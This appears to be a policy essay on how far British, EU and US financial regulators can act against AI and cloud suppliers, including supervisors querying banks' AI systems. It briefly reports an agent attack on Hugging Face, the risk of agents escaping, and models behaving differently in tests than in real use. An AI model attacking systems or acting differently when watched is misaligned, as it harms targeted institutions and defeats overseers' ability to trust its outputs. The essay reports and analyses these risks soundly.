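
A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then set standards for the services the supplier sells to financial firms, demand information and order it to fix weaknesses. They cannot fine the supplier, but they can criticise it publicly and, as a last resort, stop it from serving financial firms.

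The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any providers, and the Treasury Committee said it could not see why ministers had been "so slow to use the new powers". The Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. It also wanted the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to make a formal recommendation to the Treasury if progress stalled.

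Breeden confirmed on 1 April 2026 that there were still no designations. She said preparations were advancing and Treasury officials were gathering evidence. She also said the Financial Policy Committee would keep monitoring progress, but not that it would make a recommendation. Some delay is reasonable, since a company may contest a designation and officials need to show which services matter. But the regulators finished their rules in November 2024, so the Treasury had had more than a year to collect this evidence.

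In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 critical technology providers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They identified the providers partly from financial firms' registers of their technology suppliers. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, and data, telecoms and consulting companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks may still use those two companies' models through a listed cloud provider.

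European overseers can inspect these providers and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to supply information risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, that is at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. The overseers cannot impose this penalty on a provider for rejecting a recommendation. National supervisors can eventually make banks suspend the service, but a large provider may reasonably doubt that they would, because moving many banks off a major cloud at once could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

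Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned in November 2026 that AI was deepening the financial sector's dependence on a few large technology companies, according to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*. Both regimes address what happens to banks when a supplier's service fails, but neither gives financial supervisors the power to decide whether a new model is safe to release. A laboratory that sells nothing to banks could still build a model that criminals use against them.

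### Should supervisors connect their own AI to banks?

Authorities already use AI for some of their own work. The Bank of England uses it to help forecast economic growth and distress at banks. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* describes an ECB study that tested several methods of identifying risks in the ECB's financial stability reviews from 2004 to 2025. GPT-based models identified the risks more precisely than a method that matches words against a list. Officials had already found and written about those risks, so the study is weak evidence that AI would spot a new one.

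In a much more ambitious proposal, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann suggest that supervisors build their own AI systems and link them directly to those of banks and funds. The supervisor's system would send a possible shock to each firm's system, which would return the trades it would make. Firms could do this without handing over all their data. The supervisor would add up the trades, work out how they would move prices, and repeat the exercise with the new prices.

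The repeated questions are important. Suppose a jump in interest rates would lead firms to sell £10 billion of bonds, and every £10 billion of sales lowers prices enough to trigger another £6 billion. The second round of sales is £6 billion, the third is £3.6 billion, and so on:

total sales = £10 billion / (1 − 0.6) = £25 billion

A supervisor that asks firms only once how they would respond would prepare for less than half of the selling. The Bank of England's exercise with 50 firms took more than a year to run two rounds. Linked systems could run dozens of rounds in an afternoon. The supervisor could also test its own plans, for example by asking how firms would respond to an offer of emergency loans.

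The answers might be misleading, because a firm has an incentive to make its system look calm to the supervisor. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so the answers could be wrong even if nobody at the firm meant to deceive. Supervisors could compare a firm's answers with what it later did in a real shock, but severe shocks are too rare to provide much of a record.

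The links would also create a new shared dependency. An attacker who broke into the supervisor's system would be connected to every large bank. And if the system mistakenly warned 100 firms about the same bond, they might all sell it, because they would trust the warning more than a rumour. Much of this danger comes from connecting to live systems. A supervisor could instead query copies of them that cannot trade, keep its conclusions away from firms' trading systems, and check its model against a second one from another developer. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would keep most of the benefit, because the supervisor mainly needs to know in advance how firms would react together.

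### Bailey's requests to governments

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), he warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across markets. He thought the danger was especially great because third-party suppliers are so concentrated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

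Bailey also wrote that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies develop, release and deploy advanced frontier models, as quoted in The National's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). He said this increased risks "for the financial sector and beyond". According to the FSB, he asked authorities to support safe release and deployment and financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack.

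The quoted passages come no closer to existential risk than the word "beyond". Bailey's argument is about cyberattacks and market confidence, and a central bank governor can want a dangerous model tested without having any view on extinction. But a protocol would have to settle who tests the model, which results are bad enough to delay its release, and whom to tell if an agent escapes, and those questions matter for both worries.

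Bailey had already asked for part of this in July, when he replied to a Daily Mail article that called the Bank's cyber defences unsophisticated. He rejected the claim but said the Bank wanted stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*.

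Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, reports that by late September Bailey wanted models tested before and after deployment, with lessons drawn from incidents, and did not think regulation was the place to start. In a speech in Zurich in November, he again asked for more model testing and for incident reporting.

Starting with tests makes sense because a rule that bans "dangerous" models is little use until somebody can measure the danger. Tests after deployment are also useful if models behave differently once people use them. But without a legal duty, testing and reporting depend on the developer's goodwill, and a developer with a worrying result has a commercial reason to withhold it.

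The Hugging Face attack shows why prompt reporting matters. A bank with the same weakness would have had no public warning until three days after the intrusion ended, and nobody could have told it which developer to call until a week after. A duty to report incidents would not have made OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner, so developers would also need a duty to monitor agents during tests.

### Where financial authorities' powers end

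Financial authorities get their powers from laws about banks, markets and the companies that serve them. The table shows how far those powers go in Britain.

| Problem | What the financial authorities can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs an unsafe agent | Restrict or fine the bank, and act against the responsible manager | Change the model for its other users |
| Many banks depend on one AI supplier | Set and enforce resilience standards, once the Treasury has designated the supplier | Decide what models the supplier develops |
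| A laboratory builds a model that can break into banks | Warn banks, test their defences, and ask the government to act | Delay or stop the model's release |
| Criminals download an open-weight model | Make banks prepare to recover from attacks | Recall the copies |

The Financial Policy Committee can make recommendations to anyone, including AI companies, but companies outside financial regulation can ignore them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation, so Bailey can use its findings but cannot ask the institute to block a release.

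American regulators face a similar limit. They can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. A council of regulators can also put a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure would endanger the financial system, but only when at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets is financial. An AI developer that earns its money from subscriptions does not qualify, however much damage its models could do to banks. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled", CNA reported, but the Federal Reserve has no general power to require them to improve those controls.

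Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines. The ECB can supply evidence that a model threatens banks, but the Commission decides what to do. Its decision would not bind a laboratory that kept the model outside the EU, and attackers there could still use the model against European banks.

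Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, has compared the international cooperation that AI needs to nuclear non-proliferation. According to The Next Web (2026), neither the G7 nor any other existing institution provides it. In June the G7's leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, which falls far short of inspections. AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them in minutes. Inspectors would probably have to watch the large data centres where companies train new models, and no financial authority has the legal power to do that.
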